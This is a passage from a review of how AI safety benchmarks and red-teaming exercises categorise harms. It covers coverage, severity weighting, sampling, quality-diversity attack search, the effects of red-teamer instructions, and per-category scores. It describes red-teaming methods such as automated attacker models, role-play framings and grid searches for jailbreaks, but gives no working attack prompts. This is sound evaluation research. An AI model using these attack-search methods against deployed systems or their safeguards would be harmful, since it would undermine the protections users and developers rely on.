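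French and Swahili each had material originally written in the language for four of the six categories, and Hausa had it for two. Translated material filled the remaining French and Swahili categories, but Hausa had nothing on self-harm. A multilingual dataset could therefore cover every category overall and still lack some categories in some of its languages. Translated prompts may also miss the expressions that native speakers use, because people often discuss self-harm and sex indirectly.

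Onuoha and colleagues also traced the same pool of Swahili tweets through four datasets, each with different categories, so adding up the four totals would count many tweets more than once. In another case, the paper for a benchmark described 986 Hausa prompts, but the public release had only 300. Calculating coverage from the paper would overestimate the coverage of the data developers can download.

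Finer categories can reveal gaps that broad ones hide. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) maps 40 benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Most of its broad risk categories have benchmarks that mainly address them, but none of them tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it summarises earlier parts of a long task to save space.

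However, finer splitting doesn't always change the result. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) audited public benchmarks using a grid of attackers' targets and techniques instead of a list of harms. They found that the benchmarks covered at most 6 of the 24 cells, and that splitting the largest entries in their taxonomy did not change this.

### Harms that are not on the list

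A dataset can score perfectly on share and balance even if the list omits a common or serious harm. Label-free measures don't need a list, but they describe only the requests that have been collected. A harm with no collected requests has no embeddings, and an empty region of the embedding space could represent either a missing harm or text that nobody would write.

Most safety benchmarks don't search for unlisted harms. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 of them:

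| What the benchmark mainly examines | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Risks that its designers defined in advance | 170 |
| New examples of risks that researchers already expect | 33 |
| Problems documented elsewhere but rarely tested as safety risks | 5 |
| Unforeseen risks | 2 |

The counts depend on the researchers' own classification, and the researchers describe them as indicating trends rather than as precise measurements. A benchmark with a fixed list can still be useful for comparing models, but covering the whole list does not mean covering the full range of harm.

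Sá and colleagues found such an omission when they merged their three sources. None had a category for requests that push a specialised assistant outside its permitted role, such as asking a shop's chatbot for political opinions. They wrote ten requests of this kind and tested ten from each of their seven categories on two small models. For each model, human reviewers found seven failures, four of them in the new category. Ten requests is a very small sample, though, and many people wouldn't call a chatbot's political opinion harmful.

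A list of categories can also leave existing material out of a coverage count. Onuoha and colleagues found a carefully made Swahili test of whether AI agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Neither harm fitted their six categories, so the test added nothing to their coverage table. They acknowledged this and discussed the test separately. Readers could conclude from the table alone that nobody had tested fraud in Swahili, or wrongly assume that Swahili was well covered in general if they knew only about the test.

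Converting datasets to a standard list causes similar losses. *SalamahBench* (2026) maps several Arabic safety datasets to the MLCommons hazards. Misinformation, unethical guidance and overreliance on chatbots had no suitable hazard, so the researchers grouped them under a harmful "Others" category. They put microaggressions and many politically sensitive topics under a harmless "Others". Entropy calculated on the result would count the harmful "Others" as a single category and hide the differences between the harms in it.

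### Evenness, severity and frequency

Measuring evenness gives every sub-category equal weight. With 100 sub-categories, a perfectly even dataset has 1% of its requests about biological weapons and 1% about defamation. Such a dataset may be sensible for checking that a model refuses each kind of request, but it's a poor basis for estimating how much harm the model would cause.

Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard. Severity weights need expert judgement. For a test about teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues took four levels from a clinical assessment and asked experts to weight them. The resulting weights were 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, though other experts might well choose differently.

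Frequency is easier to measure, at least for common requests. Yu and colleagues suggest combining a model's refusal rate with the share of real queries in each category:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries

They applied this to Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model. The refusal rates came from tests based on the AIR 2024 categories, and each category's share of queries came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The model refused 97.8% of self-harm prompts and 95.1% of prompts about hate or toxicity. Self-harm accounted for 0.05% of WildChat queries and hate or toxicity for 0.14%.

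| Category | Not refused in the test | Real queries per million | Estimated unrefused queries per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate or toxicity | 4.9% | 1,400 | 69 |

The model failed to refuse hate prompts at about twice the rate of self-harm prompts, but the estimated number of unrefused queries is about six times as high for hate. A dataset with the same number of prompts in each category would show only the twofold difference.

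These estimates are rough because they assume that real queries are as easy to refuse as test prompts in the same category, and that both sources define the category the same way. An answer that isn't a refusal may also be a good one. For example, someone who mentions self-harm may need a supportive reply, and refusing to respond could be worse.

Frequency and severity can also point in opposite directions. If fⱼ is how often people make requests in category j, rⱼ the refusal rate and sⱼ the average severity of an unrefused request, an estimate of total harm would be:

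expected harm = Σ fⱼ(1 − rⱼ)sⱼ

A request for serious help with a biological weapon may be so rare that a sample of a million conversations contains none. Its estimated frequency would then be zero, and so would its contribution to the total, however severe the harm. Testers therefore have to include requests involving rare catastrophic harms deliberately instead of waiting for them to appear in user data.

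### What real conversations contain

Real harmful requests are often spread much less evenly across categories than those in test datasets. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models refuse, drew harmful prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and sorted them by Llama Guard 3 category. Most were about hate, sexual content or child sexual exploitation.

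To broaden coverage, the researchers first built a core of 140 prompts, with ten in each of the 14 Llama Guard categories. They preferred prompts from SORRY-Bench, which is balanced across its own categories by design. That balance evidently did not carry over to the Llama Guard categories, four of which had fewer than ten suitable SORRY-Bench prompts. The researchers filled those gaps with prompts from the real conversations.

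They then added 60 more real prompts, limiting the number from each category. The final set of 200 has between 10 and 25 prompts per category. Its entropy is about 3.70 bits, which gives an effective number of 13.0 categories out of a possible 14. This figure is high largely because of the quota and the limits, so the counts in the final set can't be used to estimate how often users make each kind of request.

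The concentration in the original conversations reflects the people who used those chatbots, and a classifier that misses some kinds of harm would make those kinds seem rarer than they are. Some users were probably testing the models or joking. Even so, the data suggests that a dataset with equal numbers in every category represents ordinary traffic poorly. Developers who want to know how often their models fail in use need a sample weighted by how often each category occurs. They also need a sample with equal numbers in each category to check the rare ones.

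### What reported incidents add

Conversation logs record what people asked for, but usually not whether anyone was harmed. Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) describes several earlier studies that built taxonomies from such reports, including one based on 321 privacy incidents. This approach can reveal categories that a company's rules or a researcher's theory would leave out.

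Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, argues for basing child-safety tests partly on incidents. One reason is that lists that start from regulation or theory are well organised but may leave out failures that occur in products people use. Expert knowledge is still necessary, because a news report may describe what happened without explaining why it harmed a child.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), the largest collection of child-related incidents, supports this concern. It classifies 1,331 publicly reported cases and argues that most AI harm taxonomies lack evidence specific to children and describe harm to their development too vaguely. It also recommends measures outside the model, such as checking users' ages and getting consent before depicting someone. Some of the harms therefore can't be listed as harmful requests. If a toy encourages a child to use it for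 too long, for example, there may be no harmful request to refuse.

Comparing incidents with existing lists of risks requires another round of labelling. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares harms in reported incidents with the risks that developers mention in their model documentation and those in a research database. The researchers had a language model classify each incident three times and kept only the categories it assigned at least twice. This removes occasional mistakes but not those the model makes consistently.

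Incident reports also have gaps. Journalists are more likely to report a dramatic or unusual case than a routine one, and a successful forgery may never be noticed. AI companies' reports on misuse include only the cases a company has detected and is willing to publish. Finding a harm in any of these sources is a good reason to add it to a list, but a harm missing from all of them may still belong there, especially if a single case could be catastrophic.

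## Whether more specific targets uncover more failures

The argument for finer categories is that testing specific targets reveals weaknesses that a general collection would miss. Simple probability supports part of this argument, but whether the rest holds depends on how models fail.

### The sampling argument

Suppose a model answers a share p of the requests in a sub-category when it should refuse them. If a tester sends n independent requests from that sub-category, the chance of finding at least one failure is:

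P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p = 20%, one request has a 20% chance of finding a failure, and ten requests have an 89% chance of finding at least one. A random sample seldom includes ten requests from a rare sub-category. If forgery makes up one in a thousand requests in a general collection, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about one forgery request, and the chance that it includes a forgery failure is 1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.2)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 18%. A tester who makes forgery a separate target can write ten forgery requests and have an 89% chance of finding a failure.

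More specific targets help testers find failures only if failures cluster by sub-category. If a model answers 2% of harmful requests on every subject, ten forgery requests have the same chance of finding a failure, about 18%, as ten requests about anything else. Sub-category labels are also a poor guide if failures depend on the jailbreak tactic. A model might refuse every plain request but answer harmful requests on any subject when they are framed as role-play, and a tester who sends only plain requests would miss this even across 100 sub-categories.

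*PSALM* (Zhou, Poon and colleagues, 2025), a paper on testing computer programs, describes a similar method called partition testing, in which a tester divides the possible inputs into groups and takes test cases from each. Ideally, either every input in a group makes the program fail or none does, so one test is enough for the whole group. Sub-categories of harm are much less uniform, since a model may refuse one forgery request and answer another.

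Zhou and colleagues also cite proofs that proportional sampling, which takes tests from each group in proportion to its size, is at least as good as random sampling at finding a fault, however the tester defines the groups. The guarantee doesn't apply to a red-teaming dataset with equal numbers in every sub-category, because that dataset isn't proportional.

For example, suppose 90% of the possible requests concern fraud and 10% concern forgery, and a tester can send only ten. The model answers 10% of the requests in one of these sub-categories and refuses everything in the other. The chance of finding at least one failure is then:

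| How the tester chooses ten requests | If the weakness is in fraud | If the weakness is in forgery |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 61.1% | 9.6% |
| In proportion (9 fraud, 1 forgery) | 61.3% | 10.0% |
| Equally (5 fraud, 5 forgery) | 41.0% | 41.0% |

Proportional sampling hardly improves on random sampling here. Equal sampling makes finding a forgery failure four times as likely, but it reduces the chance of finding a fraud failure by a third. Giving the rare sub-category this extra attention may be sensible if the harm is severe, or if developers have already tested the common sub-categories thoroughly.

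A tester can also shift effort between categories during the test. *CART* (2026) describes a system that starts from fixed benchmark cases and adapts its later attempts to the model's answers. The paper compares each risk category's share of the attempts with its failure rate, which separates categories that fail often after few attempts from those that take up much of the search. A tester who shifts effort this way may abandon a category too early. If the true failure rate is 20%, the model will still refuse the first three requests 51% of the time.

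### Instructions that name a narrower harm

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the instructions given to red-teamers can significantly influence which risks an exercise covers. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated) and found that the instructions varied in 13 ways. For example, Ganguli and colleagues told crowdworkers only to make the AI "behave badly", while other researchers supplied a list of harms with criteria for each.

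The experiment used five real sets of instructions written for human red-teamers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three harm domains at three levels of specificity, which produced 45 versions. An attacker model wrote 100 prompts from each version and tried each one on five open-weight models, making 22,500 attacks. Technical failures reduced this to 20,812 usable answers. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

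The overall success rate was 18.3% at the broadest level, 16.1% in the middle and 17.3% at the narrowest. The three domains followed different patterns:

| Domain | Broadest target | Middle target | Narrowest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | Any physical harm: 14.6% | Loss of life: 13.1% | Loss of life, with a particular poison as an example: 12.5% |
| Autonomy harm | Any loss of autonomy: 19.2% | Loss of intellectual property: 18.9% | The same, with a particular novel as an example: 15.3% |
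| Psychological harm | Any psychological harm: 20.7% | Self-harm: 16.0% | Self-harm, with a particular method as an example: 22.7% |

The U-shape for psychological harm is the most consistent of these patterns, appearing in all five target models, while the steady decline for autonomy harm appears in only two. No single model shows the pattern for physical harm. On GLM-5.2, the largest target, the success rate fell from 13.9% to 5.1% and then barely changed, while on Mistral-Small it rose from 11.5% to 15.7%. An average across models would therefore be a poor basis for deciding how to test any one of them.

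It's also hard to separate the effect of narrowness from that of subject matter, because each domain had only one narrower target and one example. Intellectual property is a very different subject from a chatbot that overrides its user's decisions, and the success rate might change for that reason alone. The effect of specificity was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but all 20,812 answers concern the same nine targets. Testing several sub-categories at each level could have shown whether narrower targets generally behave this way.

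The attacker model sometimes strayed from its assigned subject even when its instructions were narrow. The initial prompts for the intellectual-property example included requests about making illegal drugs and a request for the opening page of the US Constitution, which is in the public domain. Broad instructions also produced some harmless prompts, such as a request to explain climate change. The success rates therefore partly reflect how well a fairly small attacker model followed its instructions.

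The instructions also differed in whether they included examples and definitions, which taxonomies usually contain. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. The rate was 15.1% with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7% without them. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker something to imitate, whereas a definition sets a boundary that may trigger refusals. But the rewritten instructions kept the examples and definitions of the originals, so these comparisons are between five documents that differ in many other ways. Length also mattered, and medium-length instructions did worst.

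Feffer and colleagues repeated the work with a leading commercial model, which they don't name. When they used it as an additional target, it resisted more attacks than the others, and adding its answers to the analysis didn't change the direction of any effect. When they used it to rewrite the instructions and write the attacks, success rates rose and were again highest at the broadest level and lowest at the middle level. They tested these attacks on only the commercial model and three of the original five targets.

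The replication is less convincing for examples and definitions. With the stronger attacker, neither effect was significant when the analysis accounted for differences between the five originals (p = 0.083 and p = 0.182), but both were significant without that adjustment. The researchers removed the adjustment because, with five originals, it is hard to separate the effects of an original's examples and definitions from those of its other features. That difficulty is also a reason to be cautious about both effects.

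The choice of harm domain had a clearer effect. In the main experiment, a typical change of domain altered the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model. A model's reported resistance to attacks therefore depends on which harms the instructions named.

The study does not show whether specific instructions uncover more kinds of failure. Feffer and colleagues say that instructions might affect the number of harms discovered, but they report only success rates.

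### A third level of categories

An experiment at Google found a clearer benefit from detail. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes test queries from a three-level taxonomy. A language model generates the first two levels, and experts review them. A second model, trained on 2,576 expert-written examples, adds three keywords to each second-level topic. For a test of cultural knowledge, the levels might be heritage, then food, then recipes. The system also searches published sources for the people and countries each topic affects, and includes these details in the queries.

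The researchers tested four unnamed mainstream models on medical advice and self-harm. They compared queries from the first two levels with queries from all three, and with two outside sets. The average failure rates across the four models were:

| Source of the queries | Medical advice | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with a general instruction | 6.5% | 5.1% |
| Human writers | 23.6% | 7.9% |
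| NodeSyn, two levels | 24.86% | 13.76% |
| NodeSyn, three levels | 29.78% | 16.47% |

Adding the third level raised the failure rate for every model in both domains, though by only half a percentage point for one model on self-harm. Two levels already gave most of the advantage over the general instruction. The comparison with the general instruction isn't quite fair, however, because for medical advice it called for explicit demands for a diagnosis or treatment and attempts to get round refusals, which a model may recognise easily.

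Rashid and colleagues ran a one-tailed test, which tests only for an increase, and got p = 0.0027 for medical advice and p = 0.0076 for self-harm. A two-tailed test would double these values to about 0.005 and 0.015, both still below the usual threshold of 0.05.

A more serious weakness is that the test pools the answers from all four models and treats them as independent. Each query went to every model, and a query that makes one model fail probably makes the others more likely to fail. If all four always failed on the same queries, the effective sample would be a quarter of its apparent size, the test statistic would halve, and the one-tailed p-values would rise to about 0.08 and 0.11. The models failed at different rates, so the true p-values are probably between these and the published ones. The evidence is weaker than the published figures suggest, although the consistent direction is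 encouraging.

A judge model decided which answers were failures. Human reviewers checked 700 of its ratings and found 60 errors, or 8.6%. That error rate is larger than the gain from the third level, which was 4.9 percentage points for medical advice and 2.7 for self-harm. If the judge wrongly reversed 8.6% of verdicts in both sets, the errors would shrink the measured gain to about 83% of the true one. But if it wrongly failed more answers to the detailed queries, it could produce a gain where none existed. Separate error rates for the two sets would show whether this happened, but the paper gives only the overall rate.

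The results also provide little evidence about malicious intent. A medical answer failed if the model gave information without stating that it was an AI or could not give medical advice. An answer could therefore recommend a specific dose after a disclaimer and pass, while sensible general information without a disclaimer would fail. Queries related to malpractice liability were among the main sources of failure, though a question about liability doesn't obviously need a medical disclaimer.

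For self-harm, an answer could fail by encouraging the user or by discussing the subject without offering sources of help. Many of the queries took the point of view of health professionals or researchers, so their labels describe a sensitive subject rather than a harmful goal the user has. A third level of detail may therefore not have the same effect on requests for help with forgery.

Three separate guard models flagged 0.56%, 1.44% and 4.21% of self-harm answers to the three-level queries as violations, far below the judge's average of 16.47%. Rashid and colleagues attribute the gap to weaknesses in the guards. Some of it must come from the definitions, because one guard applied a rule about harmful content that did not require an answer to offer help.

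### Why detail can help or hinder

The two experiments added different kinds of detail. Feffer and colleagues' physical-harm instructions became more alarming as they narrowed, and the narrowest named a poison. A well-protected model can detect such a request from a single word. The sharp drop on GLM-5.2 fits this explanation, and the rise on Mistral-Small suggests that a model with weaker protection may respond differently.

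NodeSyn's third level adds topic keywords, and the system separately adds details from published sources, such as an occupation or a country. This ordinary context can make a query look less like the examples that models learn to refuse. One guard model classified 13.69% of the human-written self-harm queries as safe, compared with 56.35% of the three-level ones. But the "safe" label may often have been correct. For example, a nurse who asks how to assess the severity of an injury is asking a legitimate question about self-harm.

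Detail can make the same request easier or harder to recognise as harmful. A request that explicitly mentions counterfeiting a residence permit is easy to recognise. Another might describe a particular country's paperwork without naming any crime, and a model might answer it because it looks like an administrative question. Both would belong in the forgery sub-category if the writer's aim were clear from the text. An experiment could separate the two effects by varying the severity of the harm and the amount of context independently, but neither study did this.

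The studies also define failure differently. Feffer and colleagues counted answers that complied with harmful requests, while Rashid and colleagues also counted answers that lacked disclaimers or sources of help. In one comparison by Wan and colleagues, the choice of evaluator and cutoff changed which of two models appeared more robust. A difference in results between studies with different judges is therefore weak evidence that one kind of target works better.

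### More successes without more discoveries

Even a reliable increase in the success rate would not show that a tester had found more kinds of failure. Suppose one tester sends 1,000 requests spread over 100 sub-categories and gets 100 harmful answers, five in each of 20 sub-categories. Another sends 1,000 requests concentrated on three sub-categories where the model is known to be weak and gets 300 harmful answers, which is three times the success rate but covers far fewer sub-categories.

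| | Spread over 100 sub-categories | Concentrated on three |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 10% | 30% |
| Sub-categories with a failure | 20 | 3 |

The second tester has the better success rate and may have excellent material for fixing those three weaknesses, but the first has learned much more about where the model fails. A paper that published only the first row would make the second tester's method look three times as good.

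Counting distinct failures requires a rule for deciding when two failures are the same. Counting each wording separately inflates the total, because a slightly reworded forgery request counts as a new failure. Counting sub-categories is easy, but it treats every failure within a sub-category as one, and the total depends on how finely researchers divide the list. For example, splitting forgery into passports, permits and diplomas can raise the count from one to three.

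*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses several measures, including the number of unique confirmed vulnerabilities found per unit of time, how many of six threat categories contain at least one, and how much each vulnerability differs from known attacks. The researchers also check whether a failure recurs in independent trials, which matters because a model may answer a request once and refuse it the next time. Together, these measures are more informative than a success rate, but six categories are too few to show whether finer targets help.

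### Searches that keep one prompt per category

Some automated methods are designed to find failures in many categories instead of many failures in one. An influential example from 2024 is Rainbow Teaming, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes in detail. Rainbow Teaming uses a grid in which each cell represents a combination of features, such as a risk category and an attack style, and holds one prompt. The program creates new prompts by altering existing ones. If a new prompt belongs in an occupied cell, a judge compares the target model's answers to both prompts, and the program keeps the prompt that worked better.

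Each cell holds only one prompt, so a hundred similar forgery prompts can't fill the grid. Empty cells also show where to search next, which directs effort to combinations that a search for the highest success rate would probably skip.

Filled cells still don't necessarily represent separate weaknesses. The method works partly because a prompt that succeeds for criminal planning may also succeed for cybercrime after small changes. This makes the search efficient, but it suggests that the model may have the same weakness in both categories. Both prompts would count as successes in the grid, even though a single improvement to the model might block them both.

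The usual summary of such a search is its coverage:

coverage = filled cells / all cells

When a grid has two features, coverage (the share of cells filled) may not show how widely the search has explored each one. Suppose a grid has 14 risk categories and ten attack styles, making 140 cells. One search fills every cell for only five risk categories, so its coverage is 50/140, or 36%. Another finds one successful prompt in each of the 14 risk categories, so its coverage is only 10%. The first search has found more ways to attack the model, but the second has found failures in nearly three times as many risk categories.

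Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, extended the approach by training several specialised attacker models instead of altering individual prompts. Their grid combines the 14 Llama Guard 3 categories with a list of attack styles. They report a 27.63% improvement in coverage over earlier methods across models including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat.

This is good evidence that searching with explicit categories fills more combinations of harm and style. Because coverage counts combinations, it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from new harms rather than new styles. The categories are also broad. Non-violent crime includes forgery, fraud and labour trafficking, so one successful fraud prompt fills a cell even if no prompt about the other two succeeds. Comparing a grid that uses 14 domains with one that uses TRIDENT's 100 sub-categories, with the same number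 of attempts, would test whether finer labels help.

Llama Guard 3 also scores the answers in Wang, Xue and colleagues' main example, so any harms it tends to miss will look like empty cells. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) uses a measure with ten harm categories and estimates that a standard toxicity classifier covers only about half of them. A search that relied on that classifier could produce serious failures in the other categories and discard them.

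The same designers tested what the grid itself contributes by replacing the search with random prompts, and coverage collapsed on every target model. In the few cells that the random prompts filled, the average score on Llama-3-8B was still a high 0.85, so severe failures don't show that a search was broad. On GPT-5-Mini, the grid search reached many cells, but its quality never rose above 0.50 and it scored zero on the paper's separate diversity measure. Counting filled cells without requiring a minimum score would have made this look like broad discovery of failures.

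Other grids don't sort prompts by kind of harm at all. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) sorts them by attack strategy, text encoding and prompt length. With 36 combinations of strategy and encoding and six length ranges, the grid has 216 cells, and a search could fill all of them with requests about forgery. The scoring method, which looks for refusal phrases, also misclassified about 12% of a checked sample, mainly by treating ambiguous answers as refusals.

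*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) applies a similar search to models that grade reasoning. It uses a grid of five types of change and five sizes, and states that its coverage figure applies only to that grid. A coverage figure for a grid of harm categories is limited in the same way.

### People with structured instructions

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave 225 human red-teamers instructions that combined randomly chosen elements, such as which rule to try to make a model break, how hard to push, and what situation to imitate. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions also named a demographic group. Participants chose their own topics within these limits and produced 8,360 conversations.

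The researchers compared samples of these conversations with Anthropic's crowdworker data and with data from a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON. Both of those exercises gave participants more open-ended instructions. The researchers sorted all the conversations, and some that real users had flagged, into 20 clusters by similarity. The most common subjects in the structured data were gender stereotypes, racism and medical topics, as the instructions intended. Anthropic's participants concentrated on malicious use and sexually explicit stories, while many DEF CON participants tried to obtain personal data.

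Weidinger and colleagues conclude that structured instructions gave them more control without making the conversations more clustered, and that open-ended instructions did not produce broader conversations. Their published counts support the claim about control but cast some doubt on the claim about breadth. The effective number of clusters, calculated from entropy, is about 12.8 for DEF CON, 10.7 for Anthropic and 9.8 for the structured data, so the structured conversations were spread slightly less evenly across clusters. However, some DEF CON clusters concern mathematics and refusals rather than harms. The exercises also differed in their participants, models and dates, so the instructions may not explain the differences in spread.

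Neither approach closely resembled real use. The cluster for advice and recommendations held 30% of the flagged conversations from real users but only about 1% of the structured ones. A balanced set of instructions can still miss a setting where failures are common.

Specific targets helped the researchers find a pattern that broad ones would have hidden. They found no significant difference in the language model's failures by race alone or by gender alone. But adding combinations of race and gender improved their statistical model's fit for both hate speech and stereotypes, and further exploration suggested that the language model was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about some groups of non-white women. The sampling argument depends on this kind of clustering, but the result concerns the groups that conversations target, so it doesn't establish that failures also cluster by narrow types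 of crime.

### Estimating the failures that remain

A tester who counts distinct failures can also estimate how many are still missing. *STADS* (2018) adapts a method from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of undiscovered species from how often they have seen the known ones. If most species have turned up only once, there are probably many more to find. If nearly all have turned up repeatedly, the search may be close to complete. One estimate of the total number of kinds is:

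Ŝ = S + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here S is the number of kinds of failure seen so far, f₁ is the number seen exactly once, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. Unlike a plain success rate, the formula estimates how many kinds remain undiscovered. If a tester finds 12 kinds, six of them once and three of them twice, the estimated total is 12 + 36/6 = 18, so about six remain undiscovered.

The formula assumes that the chance of finding each kind of failure stays roughly constant. A search that moves towards empty categories breaks this assumption because it makes new kinds more likely to appear. In a test on ordinary software, an adaptive search caused the estimate of progress to drop suddenly after a burst of discoveries, and the estimate took about 12 hours to recover. Methods that produce a new kind of failure with every attempt don't fit the formula at all.

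A red-teaming group could avoid this by using categories to search for failures and a separate sample, drawn by a fixed method, to estimate how many remain. The group would need consistent rules for deciding which failures are the same, and the estimate would cover only the kinds of request that the sampling method could produce. For example, if no one in the exercise would write a request about forged permits, the estimate would leave out failures on those requests.

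## What scores for each sub-category reveal

Labels also let a developer break down a test's overall score by sub-category. As the labour trafficking example showed, an overall score can hide a serious weakness, and a weakness in one sub-category is easier to miss when there are more of them. In a test with 44 sub-categories of equal size, a model that answers every forgery request and refuses everything else fails on only 2.3% of the requests.

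Real averages can hide weak categories too. According to *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025), which used 17 risk categories, DeepSeek-R1 refused 67.6% of risky questions overall but only 32.0% of those about discrimination. The gap between it and the best model was 10 percentage points overall and 28 on discrimination. However, the study found no harmful outputs from DeepSeek-R1, so it may have answered many of the discrimination questions acceptably instead of refusing them.

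### SORRY-Bench

Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) designed *SORRY-Bench* to give narrow topics equal weight. They combined the categories of ten earlier datasets and split vague ones, such as "illegal activities", into narrower topics. They then used GPT-4 to sort the earlier datasets' requests into these topics. Four of the researchers read every request that didn't fit and decided whether to add or divide a topic. They repeated this until all four agreed the list needed no more changes, which left 44 topics in four domains.

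The sorting also showed that the earlier datasets covered topics unevenly. Together they had about a third as many requests about self-harm as about fraud. Xie and colleagues therefore included ten requests for each topic, and wrote new ones where the earlier datasets had too few. Only 26 of the final 440 requests are identical to requests in those datasets.

Each topic has ten requests, but some topics are broader than others. One covers the manufacture and distribution of drugs, bombs, guns, and biological and nuclear weapons, so its ten requests can include only a few about each. Missionary work has its own topic, while forgery has none and would presumably fall under fraud.

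The researchers tested 56 models and measured the share of requests that each one fulfilled, meaning that it gave substantial help. The models are now long out of date, but the results show what a breakdown can reveal:

- GPT-4o fulfilled 30% of requests overall. It refused all ten requests for sexually explicit writing but answered most requests for advice on adult topics, which matched OpenAI's published rules at the time.
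- Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every request for legal advice, while most other models answered nearly all of them.
- Requests about harassment, sexual crimes and crimes against children had the lowest average fulfilment rates, at 9% to 11%.

Some of these differences reflect company policy rather than weak safety training. Twenty of the 44 topics are in the domains "potentially inappropriate topics" and "potentially unqualified advice", so a model that refused every request involving crime or hate speech and answered everything else would have a fulfilment rate of 45%, though many people would consider it safe. Xie and colleagues argue that narrow topics let users ignore those they consider acceptable, and this is an advantage over a single overall rate.

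The mix of topics may also affect which model looks safer. Mistral 7B (version 0.2) fulfilled 67% of SORRY-Bench requests, while Vicuna 13B fulfilled 32%. The order reversed on SALAD-Bench, another large collection, where the unsafe rate was 20% for Mistral and 54% for Vicuna. Xie and colleagues warn against comparing the two tests directly because the tests also differ in their settings and definitions of failure.

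More recent studies often report only a total score on SORRY-Bench. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Llama 3 with its safety training removed, and it answered 85.7% of the requests. New refusal training reduced the rate to between 1.4% and 8.0%, depending on which harmless examples the researchers included. A rate of 8.0% is 35 of the 440 requests, but the total doesn't show whether those failures are spread over 35 topics or concentrated in four.

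### AIR-Bench

*AIR-Bench 2024* applies the same idea to the 314 categories of the AIR 2024 taxonomy. A judge model scores each answer 0 if it helps with the request, 0.5 if it is ambiguous and 1 if it refuses. The refusal rate is the share of answers that score 1. In the original test of 22 models, the average refusal rate ranged from 15% for DBRX Instruct to 89% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

Although the Claude 3 models were among the most cautious, they refused fewer than 20% of requests for advice in regulated industries, which Anthropic's own policy restricted. A single score for hate speech or political persuasion would have hidden differences within each category. All the models rejected most hate speech requests that targeted people's age, but many had low refusal rates when the target was gender, occupation or genetic information. Claude 3 Haiku refused most kinds of political persuasion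 but not political advertisements.

The narrow categories may also have improved the grading. The researchers wrote separate judging instructions for each category, and the judge's agreement with human graders reached a κ of 0.86. The researchers compare this with 0.69 for an earlier benchmark that used a single set of instructions. The two figures were measured on different requests, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference.

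In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), Zhou, Liu and colleagues ran AIR-Bench and cybersecurity tests from Meta's CyberSecEval series on newer models. The table gives the share of safe responses. R1-70b is a version of Llama 3.3 that DeepSeek trained further on R1's outputs.

| Model | AIR-Bench | Cyberattack requests | Code-interpreter requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.1% | 80.9% | 95.4% |
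| Llama 3.3 | 52.9% | 27.1% | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.6% | 7.4% | 49.6% |
| R1-70b | 46.0% | 22.3% | 43.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.8% | 14.6% | 82.2% |

R1's safety score is 13 points higher than V3's on AIR-Bench but 33 points lower on the code-interpreter tests. Results also vary across AIR-Bench's 16 broader categories. Llama 3.3 beat R1-70b by 7 points overall and by more than 20 in categories such as security risks, but scored 11 points worse on hate and toxicity. A developer who chose Llama 3.3 for its higher average would have ended up with the weaker model if their main concern was hate speech.

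These results are for single messages. Precise category names don't solve two problems that Yu and colleagues point out with AIR-Bench, which doesn't test how a model behaves in longer interactions or show how its scores relate to risk once the model is in use.

### How little ten requests can show

A score for a narrow topic usually depends on very few requests. Suppose a model refuses all ten forgery requests. The sampling formula, turned round, gives the largest true failure rate p that still leaves a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n requests. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound:

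p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model refuses all ten forgery requests in a test, the upper bound on its failure rate is 25.9%, so it could still answer about a quarter of all forgery requests. With 100 requests and no failures, the bound is 3.0%. For the sub-categories in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, the bound after a perfect score would be about 10% in the smallest (28 requests) and 0.5% in the largest (599).

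AIR-Bench has an average of 18 requests per category, but these are roughly six requests in three wordings. Most categories have five to ten basic requests, plus a version of each in an uncommon dialect and another that appeals to authority. The bound for 18 requests is 15%, but if a model tends to treat all three wordings alike, the bound is closer to the 39% for six requests.

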